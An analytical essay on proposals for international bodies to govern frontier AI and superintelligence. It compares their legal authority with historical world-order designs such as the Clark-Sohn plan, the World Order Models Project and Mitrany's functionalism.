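# International institutions for advanced AI and the record of world-order designs

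## What makes an international body's authority binding

International institutions for advanced AI are bodies through which states would study, set rules for or control the most capable AI systems. A few exist, including a scientific panel backed by the United Nations. Writers have proposed dozens more, from discussion forums to a world authority that could forbid a company from training a model. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. These proposals follow a long line of world-order projects, which are attempts to design a better international order from stated values, usually with institutions and a way to establish them.

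AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants governments to license AI development, recounts that within days the UN's panel warned that safeguards were unravelling, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. One candidate to lead the UN went further, as AFP reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

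A declaration of that kind does not legally bind the governments behind it, and a treaty does not bind the United States if it declines to join. Anyone who wants an AI body with legal force therefore has to know how states have come to accept decisions they did not individually approve, and whether any of those ways is available for AI.

### Consent and the ways around it

International law starts from consent. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and it binds only the states that accept it. States usually accept a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally declaring their consent after obtaining any approval their own constitutions require. A government may negotiate a treaty and vote to adopt it but never ratify it. By September 2001, for example, only four states had ratified the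 UN convention against the financing of terrorism. No state can be forced to join a treaty, but those that ratify one must comply with it, and Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) treats these two principles together as the foundation of the whole system.

Inside an organisation, the veto preserves the same principle. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block any substantive decision. Majority voting removes the veto. In the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, more than half of the members can adopt a new convention, though it takes effect only once two-thirds have ratified it. An opt-out falls between a veto and majority voting. Since 1972 the IMO has routinely presumed that a member accepts a change unless it objects within a set time, because two-thirds became harder to reach as more countries joined.

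States give up control in two ways, which political scientists call delegation and pooling. Delegation means handing tasks or decisions to an independent body such as a secretariat, commission or court. Pooling means deciding jointly by majority vote, so that a state can lose a vote and still have to accept the result. Hooghe and Marks (2014) explain in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* that an independent secretariat may pursue its own agenda, while under pooling the threat comes from other governments. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, delegates a great deal and pools little. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but governments make the final decisions by consensus. The IMO does the reverse, with majority voting and a staff of about 300 who mostly do secretarial work. Across the 72 organisations that Hooghe and Marks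 compared, scores for delegation and pooling had almost no correlation (0.02), so knowing that a secretariat is powerful does not help predict whether a majority can outvote a member.

Either can produce supranational authority, the power to make decisions that bind member states, or firms and people inside them, without each state's consent to each decision. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, collects the ways this has happened.

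The most dramatic route is for a small group to make law for everyone. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the fifteen members of the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It obliged all 191 UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' assets. The Council took the resolution's core provisions from the convention that only four states had ratified. It also created a committee to monitor what governments did, which none of the anti-terrorism treaties had provided for. No negotiation among 191 states could have moved that fast. But any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the resolution. The Council can therefore bind the other 186 states over their objections, but not the permanent members, which include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

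Majorities can also amend an existing agreement for all its members. Certain amendments at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) bind every member, including those that opposed them, once three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve. The United States alone holds more than 15 per cent, so here too the strongest member can block a change. Many environmental treaties likewise let a majority of parties adopt revisions that bind the rest.

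The remaining route to binding authority is through courts. A state sometimes ratifies a human rights treaty with a reservation, a statement that one clause will not apply to it. International judges have occasionally ruled such a reservation invalid and applied the clause to that state anyway.

A lawyer might object that all of this still rests on consent, since each of these states joined the organisation and accepted its procedures. Helfer thinks this objection fails to account for how weak enforcement is between states. A government that dislikes a rule it never approved can usually disobey it, and each such rule makes obeying more burdensome. He describes a tradeoff in which voluntary treaties leave out states whose participation matters, while rules imposed without approval cover every state but lead to more violations.

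Whether the trade is a bad one depends on the incentives each state faces. Against terrorism, Helfer argues, states are in an assurance game. Each is willing to act if the others will, and everyone's safety depends on the most careless country, so a universal rule mostly serves to reassure them. Pollution is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by cheating whatever the others do. A rule adopted over a state's objection then does little unless something else, such as pressure from powerful countries or benefits reserved for those who comply, changes those incentives. Which of these situations states are in is probably the most important thing to settle about AI. If Washington and Beijing would each hold back provided the other did, a binding rule with good verification (checks that the other parties are complying) could hold. If each prefers to race regardless, a majority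 vote against one of them would mainly lead it to violate the rule.

*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014) sets out some scholars' view that global public goods (benefits that nobody can be excluded from, such as an intact ozone layer) call for powerful institutions with majority voting. Krisch has some sympathy for the argument but regards it as one-sided, because it neglects the question of which decisions belong at the international level.

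### Six levels of authority

Bodies differ in what their rules allow them to decide and whom the decisions bind. Six levels cover the range:

1. **Forum.** Governments meet and talk, and may issue declarations, as the G7 does.
2. **Shared scientific assessment.** Experts tell governments what the evidence is without prescribing policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model.
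3. **Non-binding standards.** The Codex Alimentarius Commission publishes food standards that countries recognise but need not adopt.
4. **Rules binding on states that consent.** The NPT is an example. A body whose members can opt out also belongs here, since a state that objects in time stays free.
5. **Decisions binding on states that voted against.** IMF amendments qualify, and so do Security Council orders to the whole UN membership.
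6. **Decisions binding directly on firms and people.** The European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union, could issue orders to steel companies.

Decisions on internal matters do not count towards the level of authority. Many organisations set their budgets by majority vote but leave every substantive rule to ratification.

A body's level describes its legal form, not whether anyone obeys it. Hooghe and Marks, who also score written rules and not behaviour, point out that drivers who break speed limits do not abolish them. The NPT is at level 4 and has 191 parties, but it did not stop North Korea from leaving and building a bomb. The UN does not recognise that departure as legitimate, but this has not changed the outcome.

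A body with a high level of authority may still not bind the strongest states, as the Security Council shows. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap compute, the processing power used to train AI systems. He assumes that no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips. The great powers would then have few material reasons to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. He would also let any signatory, including a superpower, withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

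Some statistical evidence suggests that dominant states resist strong institutions. Hooghe and Marks found that organisations in which one member is much more powerful than the others delegate less, although they found no clear effect on pooling. They argue that a dominant state loses the most freedom of action when rules replace informal arrangements. They measured power by armies, energy, steel and population, so the finding is only suggestive about states that lead in AI models.

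### What the proposed AI bodies would do

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), the fullest catalogue of proposals, reviews 49 of them and sorts them into seven models by function. A model's function does not determine its legal force, so the levels in this table are a judgement about the form each model usually takes.

| Model | Existing example | A proposal for AI | Level |
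| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI, to establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities | 2 |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, OECD | A forum that begins with informal, non-binding norms | 1 or 3 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | IMO | A body that certifies countries' oversight of AI | 3 or 4 |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An agency that approves large training runs | 4, or 6 in strong versions |
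| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | 1 to 3 |
| International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A consortium running the world's only advanced AI facility | 4, or 6 with a monopoly |
| Distribution of benefits or access | The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative, to spread access to advanced systems | 4 at most |

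Proposals in the same row can differ widely in level. Under policy coordination, Maas and Villalobos list a proposal by Trager and others for a body that would certify national regulators and leave governments to enforce the rules through trade barriers against uncertified countries. The same group includes a proposal by Chowdhury for a global body that could order companies to change a generative AI system or halt its use, which is level 6. Joint research varies in the same way. CERN runs a laboratory and regulates nobody, whereas a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI works only if somebody stops everyone else from building it.

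Maas and Villalobos criticize most proposals for being vague about the attributes an institution would need. Legal force is one of those attributes, and a phrase like "an IAEA for AI" does not specify it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that many writers doubt any single institution is the right model. Several overlapping bodies may emerge instead.

Newer proposals lean towards enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several, including Belfield's plan for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA and a secure-chip pact modeled on the NPT, as well as a conditional treaty on AI safety. It notes that these proposals depend on technical tools, such as metering built into chips, that are not yet good enough.

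The most detailed text is a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval from its authorities for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

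The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is formally level 4, because each party promises to prohibit the dangerous work within its own borders, but for a company that needs approval to train a model it would feel much like level 6. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, so neither could outvote the other. States that stay outside would get no AI chips, and might face sanctions or the disruption of their projects. This would coerce states that never consented, which a scale of legal authority does not measure. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

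### Three positions and a small number of cases

People who want an international body with strongly binding authority disagree about how to create one. Some would write its full authority into a founding treaty, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Others would start with narrow technical tasks and let authority grow out of them. This approach is in the spirit of David Mitrany's functionalism, which holds that peace grows from international agencies each doing one practical job, and Ernst Haas's neofunctionalism, which adds that integration in one sector creates pressure for integration in others. Sceptics expect neither method to bind the strongest states because, in their view, governments bargaining over their own interests decide how far integration goes.

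There are too few cases to compare methods by counting their successes and failures, and the famous cases are unusual. In Hooghe and Marks's comparison, the organisations that scholars study most were the outliers. The European Union had the most delegation, and the IMF and the World Bank had the most pooling. Larger datasets help with some questions, but Hooghe, Marks, Lenz and colleagues' *International authority* (2023), which tracks 76 organisations from 1950 to 2019, can include only bodies that states actually created. It therefore leaves out the authority that the Baruch Plan called for, which never existed, and nobody can calculate a success rate without the failures.

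A single success also cannot show which of its circumstances mattered. Western Europe in the 1950s combined a recent war, neighbouring economies and American protection. But a well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens, and it can show whether the steps a theory predicts took place, in the order it predicts and for the reasons it gives.

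## The case for designing a full authority at the outset

Supporters of a full founding treaty want states to agree on a complete institution, including its powers, voting rules and means of enforcement, before any part of it starts work. A blueprint is a comprehensive design of this kind, written before the political conditions needed to sustain it exist. Few of them expect governments to adopt one soon, but they think some dangers require an authority that covers everyone, and that building it piece by piece would leave gaps for rivals to use in the meantime.

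### What partial measures leave open

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt on anyone else, they estimate that the next country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Either pause would therefore set back the countries that joined it, and would change only who builds superintelligence and when.

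A rule that covers only hardware has a similar weakness, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The largest cluster of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate, so their draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year, 0.6 of a chip after three and 0.2 after four. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short version of the treaty. So within about four years inspectors would have to monitor home computers. A single discovery could bring that date forward. The transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor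 of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, although they dislike the idea and say such restrictions are normally a mistake.

Learning to cooperate gradually also has a weakness. States without a common authority mostly keep their agreements through reciprocity, since a government that cheats can expect retaliation later. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that this works only if there is a later chance to retaliate. With a sufficiently powerful technology, one violation might give the cheat such a lead that nobody could retaliate. Years of compliance on small matters would then be weak evidence that a state would comply when cheating could give it that lead.

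A stated goal also helps people judge smaller steps. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare two regimes for AI, one in which an international monopoly holds the most advanced systems and one in which every country accepts a cap on development. A cap could make the monopoly harder to reach, even though it can look like a step towards it. It would hold competitors close together, possibly with many of them just short of a dangerous breakthrough, and could prevent any single developer from pulling far enough ahead to become the monopoly. Someone who favours a monopoly might therefore oppose a cap, so whether a cap counts as progress depends on the goal. Scher and colleagues work backwards from their treaty to steps governments could take now. Governments could locate the world's AI chips, develop chips that can report how their owners use them, set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and refrain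 from building secret data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the danger keeps growing. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a world where developers learn to make some class of AI systems safe and gain little from building systems beyond that class. Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, additional warheads were worth less to them, and they could agree to limits. In such a world, a club of leading powers could keep the technology to itself, set rules for its use and share some of the benefits, as under the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is the most feasible option because it has the strongest precedent. If the reward for taking risks never levels off, they think the club would reduce the number of developers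 taking risks but would not end the risk-taking.

The argument also gives stronger reasons for a rule to cover everyone than for any particular group to make it. Two powerful states could impose a universal rule on the rest without a vote. Many earlier designers of world authorities rejected that arrangement, and so had to specify much more in their plans.

### A charter for a disarmed world

Ranney's *World Peace Through Law* (2012) traces the idea of replacing war with enforceable law to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose 1789 plan for Europe combined troop reductions with a common court for disputes between nations. Each part supports the other, because a state gives up troops more readily if a court can protect its interests, and a state that loses in court finds it harder to defy the ruling if it has no troops.

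Grenville Clark, an American lawyer, and Louis Sohn, who taught international law at Harvard, applied this logic in detail in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They rewrote the UN Charter over some 500 pages so that a government could see exactly what it would be signing.

The plan called for complete disarmament over twelve years. During two years of preparation, an inspection service would count every state's weapons. In each of the next ten years, every state would give up a tenth of its original forces and arms. Because the cuts were proportional, no state would gain an advantage over another before all reached zero. A country whose army was ten times the size of its neighbour's at the start would still have an army ten times as large in the ninth year of cuts. States would keep only the police they needed for internal order.

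Somebody would then have to stop a state that cheated. Clark and Sohn proposed a UN Peace Force as the world's only military force, with between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time troops and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. Whoever controlled it could conquer any country, so the design centred on who would give the orders.

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and a large country would be unlikely to entrust its security to a body in which a few dozen tiny ones could outvote it. Clark and Sohn instead allotted votes by population, from a minimum of one for the smallest states to a maximum of 30 each for China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States. Because of the maximum, China would have had the same number of votes as the United States, despite having more than three times as many people in 1958. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council, and those four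 countries would be permanent members without a veto.

Courts would handle the disputes that used to lead to war. The International Court of Justice would decide legal questions whether or not both sides agreed to appear. Many conflicts concern questions that existing law doesn't answer, such as where a border ought to run. For these, Clark and Sohn designed an Equity Tribunal, named after the old English practice of letting a royal judge find a just solution where the common law had none. WFM Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, by the Canadian branch of the world federalist movement, explains that the tribunal could only recommend a settlement, which would become binding if four-fifths of the General Assembly accepted it. Economic sanctions, and finally the Peace Force, would then enforce it. The plan also included regional courts that could try individuals who broke the disarmament rules. Those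 courts put the plan at level 6 of the scale, although Clark and Sohn limited the authority to disarmament and keeping the peace and left other matters to national governments.

Each part of the plan removes an objection to another part. Without the Peace Force no state would dare to disarm, and without weighted votes the large states would not accept a Peace Force they did not command. This interdependence is a good argument for designing the parts together, and the U.S. government briefly adopted the same reasoning as policy. *Freedom From War* (1961), its pamphlet setting out a programme for general and complete disarmament, argued that nations were "unlikely to shed their means of self-protection" without some other way to safeguard their interests, and proposed strengthening a UN Peace Force as disarmament proceeded.

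Clark and Sohn's timetable would have started only after governments ratified the new Charter, and they relied on persuasion to get that ratification. They tried to make the legal step easier in the third edition of *World Peace Through World Law* (1966), which offered two alternative plans. One left the UN as it was and added a separate organisation for disarmament and development. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment to the Charter, but creating a separate organisation would not require an amendment.

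Later designers kept the general structure. *Global governance and the emergence of global institutions for the 21st century* proposes a remade UN with an Executive Council and a standing force of 500,000 to 1,000,000 volunteers. The General Assembly would decide the force's exact size. The lower limit is close to the upper limit that Clark and Sohn set for their standing troops.

### Preferred worlds

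Saul Mendlovitz, a law professor at Rutgers University, and Richard Falk, an international lawyer at Princeton, used Clark and Sohn's book as a teaching text in the 1960s. An obvious weakness of the book was that two Americans had written it for the whole world. In the later 1960s Mendlovitz started the World Order Models Project with support from the World Law Fund, a New York foundation. Groups of scholars from different parts of the world were each to design a better international order.

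The participants started from shared values and then turned to institutions. Falk's version had four values: less large-scale violence, more social and economic well-being, human rights and political justice, and a healthy environment. Most earlier plans for world peace left out the environment. Clark and Sohn had asked how to abolish war, but a world without war could still be poor, unjust or polluted. A designer with four values has to consider whether an institution that serves one would damage another. For example, a powerful world police force might reduce violence but damage political justice.

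Each group followed roughly the same steps. It assessed the present world against the shared values and projected where current trends would lead by the 1990s. It then sketched several alternative futures, which Mendlovitz called relevant utopias because each had to be specific enough to judge and possible to reach. The group chose one as its "preferred world" and had to explain how the transition to it would happen. This requirement was the project's main addition to the older tradition, in which the author normally wrote a constitution and left its adoption to others.

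The participants agreed on values but not on institutions. Rajni Kothari, who led the work in India, wanted much greater equality and autonomy for poorer countries and distrusted central institutions that rich countries might run. Ali Mazrui, writing from an African perspective, thought people needed to share more of a common culture before they could share a government, and called his book *A World Federation of Cultures*. Gustavo Lagos and Horacio Godoy wrote for Latin America, Yoshikazu Sakamoto led a group in Japan, and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung wrote from what he called a transnational perspective. Their shared values did not settle which steps to take, because a goal can do that only if it specifies an institution, or at least a fairly definite arrangement of power.

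Falk's *A Study of Future Worlds* (1975) is the fullest design to come out of the project. He avoided the phrase "world government" and called his proposal "central guidance". A world assembly would have separate chambers for governments, peoples and non-governmental organisations, and specialised agencies would deal with security, the economy, human development and the environment. National governments would lose power both to these bodies and to local communities, and Falk wanted the central staff to stay small. On the six-level scale, the security functions would need at least level 5, since a state could not be free to ignore a decision about its own weapons.

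The transition would have three phases. People would first become aware that the existing system could not meet the four values, then organise, and then change the institutions. Falk's *This Endangered Planet* (1971) had assigned awareness to the 1970s, mobilisation to the 1980s and transformation to the 1990s. *A Study of Future Worlds* also gives each phase its own arena. Awareness had to begin in domestic politics, mobilisation would link movements across borders, and only the last phase would create global institutions. Clark and Sohn had relied on governments to ratify a text, whereas Falk expected governments to resist and looked to citizens to push them. Because he dated the phases, readers could later check whether the pushing had worked.

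### A treaty text for AI

The AI proposals use the same two techniques, drafting treaty articles and mapping routes to a preferred future. Scher and colleagues' proposal is the closest to Clark and Sohn's. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles, most with a commentary and a list of precedents. They describe it as an illustration that governments would have to renegotiate.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means additional training of an existing model. The drafters count any training of a model built before the agreement as post-training. Otherwise a company could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to improve its best existing model. Both limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the general limit, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by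 that year. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows which scale is dangerous and because better methods will make a run of any given size more productive by the time a treaty takes effect.

A company planning to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to report its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. The company could use only training techniques on an approved list. A new Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work and could order a pause if a model in training began to show worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

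The Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, would sit above the Technical Body. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other states that joined could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendment it adopted would apply to everyone.

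This means the treaty's level differs by party. For the United States and China it is level 4, because no rule can change without their consent. For every other party it would be level 5, since the Council could bind them to amendments they had opposed. Clark and Sohn took the veto away from the strongest states and gave large populations more votes. Scher and colleagues instead give two states a veto, because they argue that nothing can work without those two countries and that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt faster. It is much easier to imagine the United States or China accepting this arrangement than to recommend it to India or Brazil, although Scher and colleagues expect the Council might later admit other states.

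Enforcement would start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, parties could carry out cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. They would have to limit the damage, publicly justify the attack and stop when the dangerous work stopped. The Executive Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

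The procedure has little force between the two leading members. A Council that acts by consensus cannot find the United States in violation unless the United States agrees, and cannot condemn a Chinese attack without China's vote. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, because they would have both countries monitor each other with their own intelligence services. Each country would comply because it knows the other is watching and could resume the race or attack, much as in the nuclear arms agreements on which the draft relies. The treaty would add shared definitions, inspections and a place to complain, which could matter a good deal in a crisis but would not amount to a higher authority over either country.

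The agreement is also designed to be hard to leave. A state would have to give twelve months' notice, three times the period Finke recommended, and in that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face sanctions or attack if it worked on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found nothing in existing treaties that goes so far. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT, and they mention stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as switches with which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's chips.

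Scher and colleagues describe a path in six stages. In the first, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and each would start tracking chips at home. In the second, they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty would enter into force only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problem and, eventually, building superintelligence carefully.

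The stages have no dates, and Scher and colleagues offer them as a hypothetical scenario. The early ones are ordinary confidence-building measures that rivals have often accepted. The hard step is from exchanging information to giving up frontier training, and nothing in the earlier stages would by itself make a government want to take it. MIRI suggests that a frightening near miss, a wave of public support or a change of mind among policymakers might. A prepared text would be most useful then, when leaders want to act and have little time to draft. Supporters of blueprints can therefore accept a slow start without giving up their position, as long as the end goal is settled first.

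### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher's approach in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is closer to that of the World Order Models Project. They describe four possible futures, rate the risks of each and choose one. In that future, the world builds an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later uses it to impose an internationally coordinated halt. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think that progress could resume safely, which might take decades. In the other three, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide (a national project), governments leave companies mostly alone (light touch), or countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

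| Future | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting dictatorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and a reader who thinks advanced AI will probably be easy to control would fill in the first column differently. Even in their ratings, the halt does no better on lock-in than light touch or sabotage. A body that can stop AI development everywhere is itself a concentration of power, and its designers would have to prevent one government from capturing it. In response to a similar worry, Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence.

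Separating the ability to halt AI from the decision to halt it is clever political design. Governments that disagree about whether AI might cause human extinction can still agree that they should be able to stop it, for instance after a terrorist attack or a serious accident. Having that ability in place also lets them mount an effective response sooner if they change their minds.

Barnett and Scher specify much less about the institution. They would control specialised chips and monitor computing facilities, but they name no members, set no voting rule, and leave the institutional questions on a research agenda of about 400 items. Their proposal could therefore be at level 4, if states accepted monitoring and promised to halt when asked, or at level 5, if a body could trigger the halt over a member's objection. They describe possible routes for the transition but give no schedule. For example,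 a world of mutual sabotage threats might turn into a negotiated agreement if both sides found ways to reassure each other, and a government running a national project might abandon it once the dangers became clear.

Some related proposals concentrate almost entirely on the mechanism. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, a global register of who holds the chips, export controls and production quotas. Experts would revise the limits as training methods improve. They say they do not assume the political will exists, and they do not settle which states would hold the button or how those states would vote on using it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which the campaigner Andrea Miotti worked on, is built around a ban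 on AI systems above a set amount of compute. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. Such a ban is level 4 if each state enforces it at home.

### One body with the most advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a more centralised arrangement they call an International Monopoly, in which a single international body would hold the most advanced AI and all countries would share the benefits under agreed rules. Its model is the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international agency in control of uranium and thorium from the mine onwards.

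The main attraction of a monopoly is that it needs less intrusive inspection than a cap. Under a cap, many companies and governments keep powerful computers, and inspectors must check what each is doing with them. Under a monopoly, nobody else may have such computers, so inspectors need only look for advanced chips held by others. The monopoly would control the supply chain for these chips and might keep its training methods secret, while programmers elsewhere could go on writing code and analysing data. It might not have to punish many rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if the United States and the European Union, for example, pooled their resources, the two might get so far ahead that even another great power would see no point in competing.

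That advantage does not hold if fairly modest AI can help a terrorist design a biological weapon. Leading the field would then offer no protection, and inspectors would have to monitor everyone.

The proposal does not give the monopoly a voting rule, but it suggests a technical substitute: a training run could start only with digital "keys" from several major powers. The United States and China might agree more readily to hold keys to a third party's computers than to each other's. A cruder safeguard would be to put the monopoly's data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. Either safeguard gives the strongest states a veto in practice, if not in law. A monopoly with the legal power to keep companies everywhere out of advanced AI would be at level 6, but it could exercise authority over a key-holding state only with that state's consent.

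The weakest part of the case is the transition to a monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a monopoly might be created deliberately or might emerge because advanced AI becomes too expensive for more than one developer. They do not set out the steps for creating one deliberately. The second route is hardly a design, since it begins with a company or country that already dominates and would somehow have to hand its position to an international body. They set demanding conditions for regimes based on inspection, including a credible path from the present and an assurance that no major power would be worse off if the regime collapsed, but their monopoly does not yet meet either of these. They also worry that a few governments might capture the body, and they expect poorer countries to distrust it. They think it is too early to choose between a monopoly, a verified cap and a club modeled on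 the NPT.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, focuses on who should write the treaty. It wants a group of willing states to call a convention modeled on the one that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. Delegates would decide by weighted majority, so that no single country could veto the text, as the Soviet Union could in the UN negotiations of 1946. The resulting authority would control the most dangerous kinds of AI and share the benefits of safe ones. That implies level 6, with membership open to all states, though the convention would have to settle how voting and enforcement work.

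This answers the question of transition unusually directly, because it replaces a negotiation that any major power can block with one that a coalition can begin on its own. The American precedent also shows that the method depends on which states join at the start. The 1787 convention proposed that the Constitution take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Rhode Island, which sent no delegates, held out until 1790, and the union could manage without it for a time. An AI authority that began without the United States or China would be missing the states where most frontier models are made.

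## The case for starting with narrow technical tasks

A convention could write a charter for AI without the United States and China, but the charter would not give either of them a reason to join. The political scientist David Mitrany expected most world constitutions to run into this kind of problem. He advised finding a task that several countries need to do and cannot do separately, creating an agency for it, and giving the agency whatever power the task requires. Ernst Haas, another political scientist, later argued that such an agency would create demand for more agencies with more power. Many AI proposals rely on some version of these ideas and begin with things most governments could accept, such as shared safety tests or a joint laboratory.

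### Mitrany's agencies

Functionalists could point to the Allied Maritime Transport Council of the First World War. German submarines had sunk so much shipping that Britain, France and their allies had to share the ships that remained, and they set up the Council to do it. *Tales of Function and Form* (Steffek, 2011) describes how it worked. Shipping ministers sat on the Council in place of diplomats, and some twenty committees of specialists each worked on one part of the problem. The Council could not overrule a government, but a minister who agreed to a plan could give the orders for it at home. James Arthur Salter, a British official who worked in the system, thought this had "practically destroyed the distinction between the advisory and the executive". Salter also wanted specialists to talk to each other before their governments had taken a position, since compromise is harder after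 a minister has announced what the national interest requires. He thought the submarine attacks had helped by making governments hurry.

Mitrany was an editor of the series of war histories that included Salter's book. Reading the manuscripts, he noticed that the warring countries had all come to manage supply and production in much the same way. He concluded that an organisation's form follows from its function. In the 1930s he came to admire the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency that ran dams and power stations across parts of seven states without any change to state borders.

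Mitrany's pamphlet *A Working Peace System* (1943) applied the idea to the world. Each agency's geographic reach and powers would depend on its task. Railways could come under a continental agency, while aviation and broadcasting needed worldwide ones. "The nature of each function tells of itself the scope and powers needed," he wrote in a 1948 article that Steffek quotes. A state that gave a shipping agency control over certain routes would hand over a slice of its sovereignty for that purpose only. It would give other slices to other agencies, which could have different members. A landlocked country might skip the shipping agency and join the one for railways, and nobody would have to settle who held ultimate sovereignty.

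An agency with a narrow technical task covers few subjects, but it can have full power over them. An aviation agency that could ground an unsafe airliner in any member country would be at level 6 of the six-level scale. By contrast, much of today's international activity on AI consists of declarations that cover every aspect of the technology but are not binding.

Scholars disagree about where Mitrany thought this would end. Steffek reads him as wanting to overcome the nation state, which he blamed for most political evil. Rosenboim (2013) argues in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* that he expected states to remain sovereign while agencies took over jobs that states did badly. On her reading, functionalism would be much easier for governments to accept.

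Rosenboim also shows how much Mitrany took from business. He advised Unilever, the Anglo-Dutch consumer goods company, from 1943 until he retired in 1960, and he thought multinational firms already knew how to organise work across borders. He expected public agencies to copy the firms' methods first and regulate the firms afterwards. That sequence could go wrong in AI, where companies build most of the frontier systems, because an agency that has to learn from the firms may depend on them by the time it tries to regulate them.

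### His objections to federations

Mitrany saw the League of Nations as evidence that states will not enforce a general pact when doing so conflicts with their immediate interests. He had worried about sanctions since the 1920s, because they fall hardest on small countries and those that share a long border with the offender. Clark and Sohn's plan for world law, published fifteen years after his pamphlet, relied on this kind of enforcement.

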